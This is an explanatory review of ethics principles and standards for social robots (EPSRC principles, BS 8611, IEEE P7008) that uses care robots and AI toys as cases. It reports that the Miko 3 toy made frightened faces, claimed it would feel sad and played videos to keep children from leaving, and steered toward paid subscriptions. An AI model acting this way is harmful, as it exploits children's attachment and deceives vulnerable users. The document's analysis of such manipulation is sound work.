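# Design guidelines for social robots: moral decisions and the prevention of manipulation

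## Social robots and the choices their designers face

A social robot is a robot with a body, designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, facial expression or touch. This excludes chatbots, which have no body, and machines such as factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners, which can work near people without engaging them. The category's boundaries are not sharp. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. A talking plush toy without motors doesn't meet this definition, but shops sell it beside robots that do, and a lonely owner may treat the two alike.

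Paro, which has the shape and fur of a baby seal, is the most studied social robot in dementia care. It does not speak, but it moves and makes seal noises when people stroke it. Engineers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology designed it on the principles of animal-assisted therapy, and the US Food and Drug Administration recognises it as a medical device, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* covered 20 studies with 1,672 participants in total, and 16 of those studies used Paro.

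Miko 3 is a robot for children. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund and describe it in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* as essentially a tablet on wheels. It changes its facial expression, moves its body and can recognise faces through a camera. Its maker advertises it as a child's "new best friend".

The U1, a humanoid robot that the Chinese company UBTech unveiled in June 2026, is at the other end of the price range. Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion* lists silicone skin, 88 servo joints and prices from 119,800 yuan (under $18,000) to 990,000 yuan. The U1 can walk on flat indoor floors but cannot climb stairs or do housework, because UBTech chose to limit it to conversation and companionship. Its software estimates the owner's emotional state from their face, tone of voice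 and manner of speaking, and adjusts the conversation accordingly. Kenney (2026) writes in *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale* that the intended buyers are lonely people and people who need support for their mental well-being.

Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, have changed what social robots can say. For decades, talking toys played a song or a phrase when a child pressed a button, and research robots followed dialogue scripts or spoke lines chosen by a hidden operator. In a robot with a language model, speech recognition turns the user's words into text, and vision software turns what the camera sees into a list of objects or a short description. The model receives this text, often with a description of the character it is to play and notes from earlier conversations. It then produces the words to speak and, in some systems, an emotional state and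 a matching gesture, such as a nod. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of such robots, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that some robots also approach people, make small talk and offer help before anyone asks. One project with people living with dementia moved over three years from a hidden human operator to control by a GPT model. The reviewers call the research largely exploratory, with methods and measures that vary widely between studies.

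Shops already sell toys that use language models. The Fuzozo, a palm-sized plush creature popular in China, contains voice recognition, a language model and a memory that lets it adapt to its owner, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered toys entering Chinese children's playrooms*. A language model makes a robot fluent, but its designer can no longer read every line before a child hears it, as the writer of a script can. The designer can still write instructions, add filters and test samples of the output.

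### Where people meet them

Nobody seems to know how many social robots there are. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of 34.2 million consumer robots (mostly household machines), almost 250,000 professional service robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids, but gives no separate figure for social robots. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), the humanoid figure excludes consumer humanoids, so it would not include a machine like the U1, and many of the buyers were research institutions or companies gathering data to train AI.

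Counts for 2026 are clearly higher, but they disagree on the total. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. The same firm's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Global Times (2026) cites an official of China's industry ministry who said that more than 40,000 humanoids were produced in China alone in the first half, with more than 100,000 expected for the full year. The official's figures cover production rather than shipments, and may also rest on a different definition of "humanoid".

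Small companions sell in much greater numbers, and the typical social robot of 2026 is soft and fits in a bag. Xinhua's *AI "pets" for China's lonely carve out market of their own* (2026) reports that, according to their developers, over 300,000 Fuzozos, more than 100,000 of the mobile robotic pet Loona and nearly 40,000 of the fur-covered desktop pet Ropet have been sold. Online sales of AI toys in China reached 850 million yuan in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

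These companions are used mostly in homes, by children, young adults and old people. A parrot-shaped one that the Chinese retailer JD.com sells for 159 yuan chats in local dialects, reminds its owner about health routines and sends activity updates to the family (The Straits Times, *Consumers warming to 'emotional' AI toys*, 2026). Some parents buy a talking toy to fill in for them. Xinhua quotes one who wrote online, "I don't always have time to be with my child."

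Care homes use robots under closer supervision. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* reports on work with Paro in four Canadian care homes since 2016, and on a year of work with Lovot, another companion robot, with 36 participants, most of them in their eighties. Relatives, students or staff supported the sessions, which lasted 5 to 30 minutes. Someone using a robot alone at home has no such support, so any safeguards must be built into the robot.

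Contact with robots is shorter in shops and public places, and the user is usually a stranger. IT之家 attributes most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to parks, shops and other public venues. The manufacturer AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and its competitor Galbot has moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies.

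### Two questions for the designer

Designers must decide how a social robot should handle moral choices, meaning those that could harm or wrong someone or that set one person's interests or rights against another's. Such choices can arise in everyday care. Suppose a robot monitors a frail man at home and sends readings to his hospital day and night, much like an example that Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Principles of Robotics*. One evening he refuses his tablets and tells the robot not to report it. Boden and colleagues hold that designers must weigh the medical benefit of such monitoring against the patient's privacy and his right to control his own life, which includes refusing treatment. They suggest time limits on stored data and an off switch.

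Those measures help, but they do not determine what happens that evening. The robot can alert a nurse, remind him again in an hour or do nothing, and its software will do one of these even if nobody considered the case beforehand. Much depends on facts that the robot may be unable to establish. If the man understands the risk and dislikes the side effects, he is exercising a right, but he may not be if dementia has made him forget what the tablets are for.

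Designers must also decide how far a robot may influence its user, for example when a child wants to stop playing. Murray and colleagues set the user's age on the Miko 3 robot to five and told it in various ways that they had to leave. In one conversation it offered to come along. In another, a researcher asked "Can I go now?", and the robot made a scared face, raised its hands to its face and moved its body from side to side. When a researcher wanted to play with friends instead, it started a nursery-rhyme video. The testers could not tell whether anyone had intended these reactions to keep children playing. Curio's Grok, a talking toy in the same test, sometimes cheerfully let the user go and sometimes protested.

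Adults carried out the tests, and the findings are examples from conversations, with no count of how often each reaction occurred. They show that a robot on sale can behave this way, but not how this affects a child. The company had written that its robots recognise explicit stop commands, and Senator Blackburn's office contrasted that statement with the PIRG findings in written questions from the US Senate. After each exchange, Miko 3 displays four suggestions, and the fourth sometimes opens content that requires a $14.99 monthly subscription. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, assessed Miko 3 among other AI toys and objected that such products tie a child's attachment to subscription payments.

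The two questions partly overlap. The man's tablets would pose a dilemma even if the robot never tried to change his mind, while the child's departure poses none, since hardly anyone would argue that a five-year-old ought to stay with the robot. Both questions arise when the robot tries to talk the man into taking his tablets.

### The vocabulary of influence

The robot might try to get the man to take his tablets in several ways. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, whether by reasons or by other means, so a robot that explains what the tablets are for is persuading. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people, without removing options or greatly changing the money or effort they require; the robot might bring up the tablets at breakfast, when the man usually agrees. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, for instance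 that his doctor is about to telephone and check. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement, as a robot would if it whimpered until the man swallowed the tablets.

Anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human traits such as feelings or intentions to things, underlies much of this. Xinhua describes an owner of three Fuzozos, Chen Yuechong, whose toys often talk about going back to their home planet to play a water-gun game. She made them a small play scene out of modelling clay to keep them happy on Earth. A person can do this while knowing that the toy is a machine, so anthropomorphism alone does not show that anyone has deceived her. But designers can use this tendency, because a toy's apparent wishes can move its owner to act.

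Authors disagree about how to define deception and manipulation, and the disagreement has practical consequences. One dispute is whether deception must be intended. When a researcher asked the robot Miko 3 how it would feel if the researcher left, it replied that it would feel very sad. If a language model composed that reply, perhaps nobody at the company meant a child to believe it, so under a definition that requires intent there may be no deceiver. Under a definition based only on effect, giving a child the false belief that the robot is sad is enough to count as deception. Manipulation is difficult to define because it is hard to decide what bypasses someone's judgement. An adult may see a robot's sad face as a joke, while a five-year-old may see the same face as a real reason to stay.

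### Asimov's laws and the case against them

The first solution many people think of comes from fiction. In a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

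Boden and colleagues, a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences who met in Britain in 2010, accept Asimov's laws as a useful starting point for discussion but reject them as rules for design. Asimov wrote the laws as a device for stories, and many of the stories are about ways around them. Engineers also could not implement the laws as written, because a robot would have to know all the ways a person might come to harm and understand every order, when people themselves often get instructions wrong. The group's main objection is that the laws tell robots how to behave, as though robots were people. The humans who design, sell and use a robot are responsible for it, so real rules should be written for them.

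The three laws fit the two cases above badly. Read literally, the first law forbids the care robot to stand by while the man skips his tablets, and because it outranks the second, the robot must disregard his order to keep quiet. The laws include no right to refuse treatment. The child's robot, however, breaks none of them when it looks frightened, unless "harm" includes a child's reluctance to say goodbye.

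The argument that rules should be addressed to designers rather than robots is strong when the question is who is to blame. It does less to settle how a robot should act, because a designer who accepts full responsibility must still decide what the robot does when the man says no.

### Principles, standards and laws

Rules for robot makers vary widely in how binding they are. Principles state what designers ought to aim for, and nobody can enforce them. Boden and colleagues drafted five such principles for two UK research councils and describe them as "not intended as hard-and-fast laws".

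A technical standard is more specific. A standards body publishes requirements or a procedure that a company can follow and an outsider can check. Compliance is normally voluntary, but a company may have to comply if a hospital buys only products that meet the standard, a contract names it, or a statute refers to it. A standard can also incorporate principles. BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution published in 2016, incorporates the British principles.

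A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish those who break it. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data about a child. Murray and colleagues recount that the Federal Trade Commission brought a case in 2025 against the company Apitor for allegedly collecting the precise locations of thousands of children without parental consent.

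Some standards are compulsory. According to Eastern Eye (2026), China has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, which is open for comment until 9 December 2026. American toy makers have long faced simpler compulsory limits. For example, a children's toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, which a laboratory can measure. A rule against exploiting a child's attachment is much harder to write this way, because its drafters must first decide what to measure and how much of it is too much.

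## Principles and standards written for robot makers

Attempts to write such a rule go back at least to September 2010, when two British research councils held a retreat on robotics. One of them, the EPSRC, funds engineering and the physical sciences, and the other funds the arts and humanities. The councils had asked only for a discussion. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the final day writing principles.

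The councils feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted the press to pay less attention to frightening predictions. Bryson reports "striking unanimity" among the participating academics that the greatest moral hazard was robots' charisma combined with people's eagerness to identify with machines. Companies and governments could exploit the resulting confusion to manipulate people.

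Boden and colleagues wrote each principle twice, in semi-legal wording and in plainer wording for the public. In paraphrase, the semi-legal version runs:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, and not robots, are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
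3. Robots are products. Makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

Bryson explains principles 1 to 3 as corrections of Asimov's laws, which require a robot not to kill, to obey orders and to protect itself. The principles place the duties on people instead. People must not build a robot for killing, its makers and operators must obey the law, and the British manufacturer must protect people from a badly made robot, with the same liability as the maker of a car or a power tool.

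The fifth principle rests on a comparison with cars. Britain has a public register of the keeper of every car but does not require dogs to be registered. Boden and colleagues prefer the car model for robots, because a person harmed by a robot could begin by looking up its keeper. The register would not settle who is to blame, since maker and user may share the fault if a robot malfunctions because of both design problems and the user's own modifications.

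### A toy with expensive needs

The fourth principle is the only one about a robot's influence on its user. Boden and colleagues think robot toys can give comfort and a form of companionship to people who lack the space, health, time or money for a pet. But once an owner is attached to the toy, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires that unfairly cost the owner or the family more money. The Miko 3 robot comes close to this case because its on-screen suggestions sometimes open subscription content, and it would be an example if it looked sad until a parent paid.

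The public wording of the principle bars makers from using an illusion of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users. The semi-legal wording adds a duty of transparency that applies even when nobody is exploited. For example, a robot seal that comforts a widow and costs her nothing further would satisfy the public wording, but the semi-legal wording would also require that she have some way to learn what the seal is.

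Boden and colleagues call this lifting the curtain, after *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain. They accept that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence and think this is sometimes desirable. But they say owners, and other people who deal with the robot, must have some way to learn its true nature, "and perhaps what it was really manufactured to do". They suggest a visible bar code, or a register where a parent could look up the robot's functions. They admit they found this principle the hardest to phrase and that putting it into practice needs more thought.

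The word "perhaps" is a significant concession. The family that bought the needy toy already knows it is a machine. It would be more useful for them to know that it is also meant to sell them things.

A register also helps only the people who consult it, and a five-year-old or a person with dementia will not. Informing a robot's owners does not protect other people from being misled, as van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) show in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots* with the case of the social robot Jibo. When the company was about to switch off its servers, Jibo told its owners that the time spent with them had been a pleasure. The owners knew that the developers had written the farewell, but recordings of it then spread on social media to people who did not know this and may have concluded that Jibo had feelings about the shutdown.

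### The dispute over the principles

Bryson defends the view that robots are artefacts that people make and own. She concludes that, because owning a person is wrong, nobody should build a robot that is psychologically or morally a person. She says the fourth principle should prevent situations such as an owner hiring a house sitter to keep the robot from being lonely.

Some roboticists object that their robots have to deceive to work, because a companion relieves depression only if its user feels less alone. Bryson answers that someone would first have to show by experiment that robots cannot engage people emotionally without deceiving them. She doubts it, given how involved people become with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind. If deception did prove necessary, people could then debate its harms and benefits. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who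 say robots need to deceive. However, the comparison with fiction works best for users who can tell fiction from fact, and the principle exists largely for those who have trouble doing so.

Others object that the principle rules out robots ever being more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that an AI is an artefact by definition. If a future AI changed what a machine can be, a maker who told users about its changed nature would still comply with the principle.

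In April 2016 Britain's main learned society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to re-evaluate the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report a heated debate there over whether robots are ever more than machines or tools. Prescott titled his own commentary *Robots are not just tools*. The participants voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine. They agreed unanimously that the principles should change "through a thorough and inclusive process". Boden and colleagues nevertheless published the principles in a journal without changing them. Bryson thinks policy documents should be hard to change, though she knows of no author who is entirely happy with this one.

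The dispute over whether robots are merely tools matters little for preventing manipulation, because a manufacturer can use a robot to manipulate a child either way.

Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, asks whether the fourth principle is correct as a statement about robots and about people's relationship with them. Collins divides the principle into a ban on deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and a requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent. Collins finds both parts fundamentally flawed because "deceptive", "vulnerable" and "machine nature" are undefined, and argues that the principle as a whole therefore misleads its readers.

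The same complaint leads van Maris and colleagues to ask who is supposed to decide that a user is vulnerable. They propose that designers treat every user as vulnerable and add further requirements for groups with special needs. This makes sense because a person's vulnerability can change without the robot's maker knowing. Someone who can laugh off a sales pitch may be much less able to do so a month later, after a bereavement. But the change makes the meaning of "exploit" more important. Designers would still need to know when an appeal to somebody's feelings becomes exploitation, and van Maris and colleagues deliberately leave aside the definition of deception.

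In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) expressed scepticism about how the fourth principle applies to actual robots, although Sorell had helped draft the principles. According to Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intentionally lead people to take it for a real human or animal. Paro can comfort people without their believing it is a live seal, so on this view it deceives nobody. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that a person who believes a robot cares about her is deceived, whatever its makers intended. They call the principle a step in the right direction, and they would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society.

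Sorell and Draper also point out a tension between privacy and safety. Round-the-clock monitoring of the man who refuses his tablets might keep him safer, but it would intrude on his privacy. Unlike Asimov's laws, which are flawed but listed in order of priority, the principles do not rank one above the other.

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, argues that the principles mix legal duties with ethical demands, so readers may think that something the law requires is optional. The phrase "as far as is practicable" in the second principle makes this worse, because legal duties are not limited to what is practicable. On the fourth principle, he notes that sellers already have a legal duty not to deceive for financial gain. He takes "machine nature" to mean that makers must not present a robot as a living being. He asks why the drafters singled out this deception, which he expects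 to be rare with foreseeable hardware.

Müller is probably right about the rarity, but the toy that costs its family money never passes for a live animal. Its owner knows it is a machine and still believes, or half believes, that it is hungry or sad. The principle would apply to almost nothing on sale if deception meant passing a robot off as alive, and to nearly every companion robot, including Paro, if any illusion of feeling were enough. The toy example suggests a more useful reading, in which a maker may let a robot seem to have feelings but may not charge for relieving them. A designer can check for this by searching the robot's scripts, and testing its language model, for displays of need that lead to a purchase.

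### What other sets of principles add

Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed replacements for Asimov's laws in *Beyond Asimov*, and Riek and Howard (2014) wrote a code of ethics for people who work in human-robot interaction (HRI). *Autonomy* is one of the values in the HRI Value Compass, a newer collection that researchers compiled from a scoping review of the literature and focus groups with experts. Van Maris and colleagues also followed their criticism with guidelines.

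| Set | Main demands | What it adds to the 2010 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Woods | People deploy a robot only if the whole human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards. The robot responds to people according to their roles. It can protect itself, provided that control passes smoothly to people. | Different treatment of people in different roles; handover of control |
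| Riek and Howard | Practitioners respect people's emotional needs and consider their tendency to form attachments to machines and to anthropomorphise them. | Attachment as a concern for the whole profession |
| van Maris and colleagues | A robot gives useful information and no personal opinions, does not mimic human social behaviour, and announces that it is a robot where its state or intention is ambiguous. Makers validate deceptive or anthropomorphic features before building them in. | Protection for every user; rules about wording |
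| HRI Value Compass | A robot that helps with a decision supports the user's best interests. | Manipulation as damage to autonomy; attention to commercial motives |

Murphy and Woods's rule about roles applies to the man who refuses his tablets. He tells the robot to keep quiet, his daughter may want a daily report, and a nurse may ask outright whether he has taken them. A designer who follows the rule must decide in advance what each of them may ask for. A robot that simply obeys whoever spoke last would break the rule, but the rule does not specify what each person should be allowed to ask for.

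Riek and Howard wrote their code for a profession, so it covers researchers who will never sell a robot. van Maris and colleagues regret that it doesn't discuss further how to address emotional needs and attachment, but they agree that laboratories need rules. They give the hypothetical example of a researcher who tests a learning algorithm with human small talk because the content is irrelevant to the test. The participants leave with a wrong idea of what robots understand. They argue that companies can hardly be expected to follow ethical guidelines if researchers set a bad example.

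Van Maris and colleagues say that a robot should avoid the word "I" except to give information, as in "I will bring you a glass of water". By this rule, Miko 3 should not have told a researcher that it would feel very sad if the researcher left. They apply the same thinking to gestures. In an earlier study by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a robot that needed to use a lift gestured for the passenger to get out, as a polite person might. Van Maris and colleagues think it would have been more transparent for the robot to back away and announce that it would wait.

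Van Maris and colleagues' ban on mimicking human social behaviour is harder to accept, since read literally it would forbid even a nod. It also contradicts their permission to use human-like features after ethical validation, and they cite evidence that such features make interactions more successful. Allowing these features after validation seems better than banning them.

The HRI Value Compass defines manipulation very broadly. The definition covers influence that is not fully transparent, or not fully in line with the user's own deliberation, including persuasion and nudging. By this definition, a robot that mentions the tablets at breakfast, when the man usually agrees, would be manipulating him even if he later thanked it. The researchers acknowledge that designers need to assess how much paternalism is appropriate, and they report that participants in care studies found it unclear where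 acceptable guidance ends.

Their experts separated autonomy, the freedom to think and decide without outside control, from physical independence, and moved manipulation from the heading of empowerment to that of autonomy. A robot that fetches the shopping makes an old woman more independent. If it also talks her into buying a brand that its manufacturer owns, it reduces her autonomy, and her greater independence does not make up for that loss. The HRI Value Compass identifies companies' promotion of their own products and interests as a common concern in both the literature and the focus groups.

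Bryson sees the influence of the 2010 principles in international policy. In a note added to her article in 2023, she argues that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are the same five in a slightly different order. She says the main change was to replace the principle on weapons with an explicit commitment to human wellbeing. China and the other G20 members accepted the OECD principles in 2019.

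*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes community discussions in which participants asked how they could tell that a robot for mental wellbeing was safe. They wanted extensive tests on a diverse range of people, quality control, and safety requirements built into the design. Commercial auditors and auditing frameworks exist for AI without a body, but they are still limited for robots. The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, does not appear to cover psychological or emotional safety. It also excludes medical devices, so an American hospital could not rely on it when buying Paro, which US regulators class as a medical device.

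### BS 8611: a procedure for finding ethical hazards

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611 in April 2016. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022). The standard extends a method engineers already use for machinery and medical devices, in which they look for possible sources of injury, judge how serious each is, and reduce the danger.

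The extension depends on three definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability that harm will occur, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards and risks under societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental headings. Van Maris and colleagues note that the list includes deception, whether or not it is intended. An assessor can therefore examine what users come to believe, regardless of what the maker meant.

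*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article in the trade press, goes through that edition clause by clause. An assessment has four main stages:

1. Find the hazards. The team considers which groups of people, or animals, the robot is likely to affect.
2. Rate each risk, in words or numbers. As a general principle, a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action.
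3. Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The team changes the design itself where it can, and adds safeguards where it cannot.
4. Verify the result. The guide lists user validation, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests.

Robots that learn may leave the factory identical but then learn different things and so pose different risks. The guide therefore recommends that designers and operators have a way to identify the changes in each one. This advice was written before language models gave robots a memory of earlier conversations, and it has become more relevant since. The guide also describes an "ethical verification system", which runs separately from the robot's main controls and monitors the ethical outcomes of its actions. Several could run side by side, one for privacy and another for the environment,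 but then somebody must decide what happens when their results conflict.

BSI wrote BS 8611 as guidance, and a company cannot claim to comply with it. A care home could ask to see a manufacturer's assessment, but no certificate of compliance exists.

BS 8611:2023 replaced the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023, according to the catalogue entry for BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and was still current in November 2026. Much of the literature on robot ethics still cites the 2016 edition. The revision updated the main table, the ethical guidelines and the clause on verification to help users identify ethical risks better (BSI, 2023). In its proposal for the revision, *Robots and robotic devices*, BSI said the update was needed because new types of robots had appeared since 2016, and warned that the guide's mitigations may not be sufficient in every situation.

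### One entry: the user becomes dependent

Winfield and colleagues tried the method on a real toy, Purrble. This small plush animal vibrates like a racing heart when it is "anxious" and calms down when a child cuddles it, which is meant to calm the child as well. The software is little more than a counter that, for example, adds a point for a touch on the back and subtracts twenty when the toy is turned upside down, so any emotion a child sees in Purrble is the child's projection. The toy cannot speak or connect to a network.

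Their assessment includes the hazard of dependency, meaning that a child could become more anxious when Purrble is not there because the batteries have died, another child has it or someone has lost it. They rate this risk as medium on a three-level scale. To reduce it, they propose limiting the child's time with the toy and adding an indicator that shows when the batteries are running low.

They leave out the verification stage, but a team could add it using the guide's list of methods. For user validation, parents might put Purrble away for a weekend and compare the child's distress with the reaction to losing an ordinary favourite toy. For expert guidance, a child psychologist might say what level of distress would be worrying. The main difficulty, which Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, is that no agreed measure exists for when a child has become too dependent on a toy, so the "medium"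 rating is a considered opinion. Comparing the toy with a human operator does not help much either, because a child who misses her grandmother also depends on her, and people do not consider that a fault in the grandmother.

Of the proposed remedies, time limits address the dependence itself, while a battery indicator only makes the toy less likely to fail at a bad moment. Winfield and colleagues assessed RoboTed, a fictional talking teddy bear, in the same way, and suggest that it could end a long play session by announcing that it needs to sleep. But to address the hazard of deception, they also advise designers to avoid language that suggests feelings. A need for sleep is not quite a feeling, but claiming one supports the same illusion. The bear could instead say that playtime is over and switch itself off, which would limit play without adding to the illusion.

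The rating should also change with the setting, because exposure is part of the definition of risk. A resident who strokes a robot seal for half an hour while a staff member sits beside her has limited exposure. A widower who talks to a companion robot all day and has no visitors has far more. A manufacturer that sells the same model for both settings needs two assessments.

Winfield and colleagues rated the risk that parents would rely too heavily on RoboTed's child-minding function so high that they recommended removing the function. They also recommended keeping a secure record of the robot's recent actions so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. They concede that a company that applied every mitigation might make a less marketable product, and whether the company could still earn an adequate return is an open question.

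The method's results depend on who uses it. Winfield and colleagues needed a team with backgrounds in psychology, ethics and several other fields to find several hazards that are not in BS 8611. One was that Purrble might become a visible sign of mental health problems and expose its owner to bullying. *EHAZOP* (2024) describes a more systematic workshop for an assistive robot. It adapts a technique from the chemical industry, in which engineers go through a process part by part and apply guide words such as "more" or "late" to imagine what might go wrong. The participants identified a range of ethical hazards, but they note that they were also the researchers who wrote the study, and they want to repeat it with a diverse group of outsiders.

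### The IEEE standards and the long wait for a nudging standard

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, addresses the ethics of autonomous systems in separate standards. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 covers transparency. IEEE 7007 (IEEE, 2021) establishes a set of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with concepts, definitions and axioms, to help people develop ethical methods for designing robots. Shared definitions would remove some of the confusion that Collins complained of if robot makers adopted them, but they do not specify how a robot should act.

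IEEE 7014 covers emulated empathy, which is technology that detects and responds to people's emotional states. IEEE completed the standard in 2024, according to its *PARs Under Development*. The draft, IEEE's *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2023), covers the design, creation and use of such systems. UBTech's U1, with its mood-dependent conversation, is an obvious candidate. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) followed in May 2026 and addresses general-purpose AI that acts as a user's partner.

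The project closest to the prevention of manipulation is P7008, on nudging, and it is unfinished. IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that authorised the work, was approved on 15 June 2017 with an expiry date at the end of 2021. In August 2026 IEEE still listed P7008 as an active draft project, and the working group had no approved standard. Some catalogues are wrong about the project's status. StandICT.eu's *Standard Ethically Driven Nudging Robotic Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* lists it as "Published" but gives no publication date.

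*Wanted*, a call for volunteers from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, explains why machines need their own nudging standard. Machines may choose which individuals to nudge, adapt their methods to each person, and learn from what works. A canteen display with fruit at eye level nudges every customer the same way and doesn't show staff who is easiest to sway. But a companion robot can try a cheerful reminder one day and a disappointed one the next, then keep using whichever gets the person to take their tablets.

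The group defines nudges more broadly than usual. An earlier description of the project, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defines them as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" that designers intend to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition covers both polite reminders and concealed manipulation, leaving the standard to separate acceptable nudges from unacceptable ones. The group has also considered nudges with social aims, which may be admirable but which the user did not request. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (2021), a conference poster about P7008, gives the examples of a system that steers people away from gender stereotypes in their language and of robots that try to enforce masks and social distancing during the COVID pandemic.

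IEEE's newer *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* refers instead to systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". It would also require organisations to produce specific documents showing that they have taken adequate steps to prevent and mitigate harm. An outsider can check whether these documents exist, whereas the 2010 principles provide no comparable check. But unless the final text also limits what the robot may do, a company could produce these documents for a robot that still makes a frightened face when a child says goodbye.

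ISO/IEC may finish first with its draft international standard on AI-enhanced nudging, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which provides definitions, guidelines, requirements and examples of use. The draft treats these nudges as a subcategory of digital nudges, a term that normally refers to choices on a screen, so it is unclear whether the standard would cover a robot's tone of voice or drooping head.

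## How robots influence the people around them

A standard on nudging needs to cover a robot's tone of voice or drooping head only if such things change what people do. Experiments with ordinary computers gave an early reason to think they might. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) summarises several by Reeves, Nass and their collaborators. When a computer asked users to evaluate its performance, they rated it more favourably than users who answered on a different computer. Users also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices, and preferred an electronic partner whose personality resembled their own.

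This work led to the Computers Are Social Actors hypothesis, which holds that people treat a machine socially when it gives social cues, even though they know it is a machine. According to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), it is enough for the machine to respond to the user, use language and fill a role that people traditionally fill. Reeves and Nass's explanation is that only humans showed rich social behaviour for thousands of years, so the brain learned to react to social cues and had no need to tell real ones from imitations.

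The strong form of the hypothesis is that this reaction is automatic and involuntary in everyone, whatever their age or expertise. Adults would then be as open to a robot's influence as children, even if they knew how the robot worked. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) treat the basic tendency as established. They add that newer machines not only give cues but also talk about their own emotions and intentions. Experiments with robots support a weaker version, in which people do respond socially, but how strongly depends on their age, the task and what the robot has just done.

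### Authority and overtrust

People may follow a robot because somebody seems to have put it in charge. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire to test this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. Half of the 26 participants in the main experiment saw it navigate badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and around in a circle twice.

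The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it lose its way.

In smaller exploratory tests, some participants followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Only obvious errors during the emergency made participants question the robot, and some obeyed it anyway.

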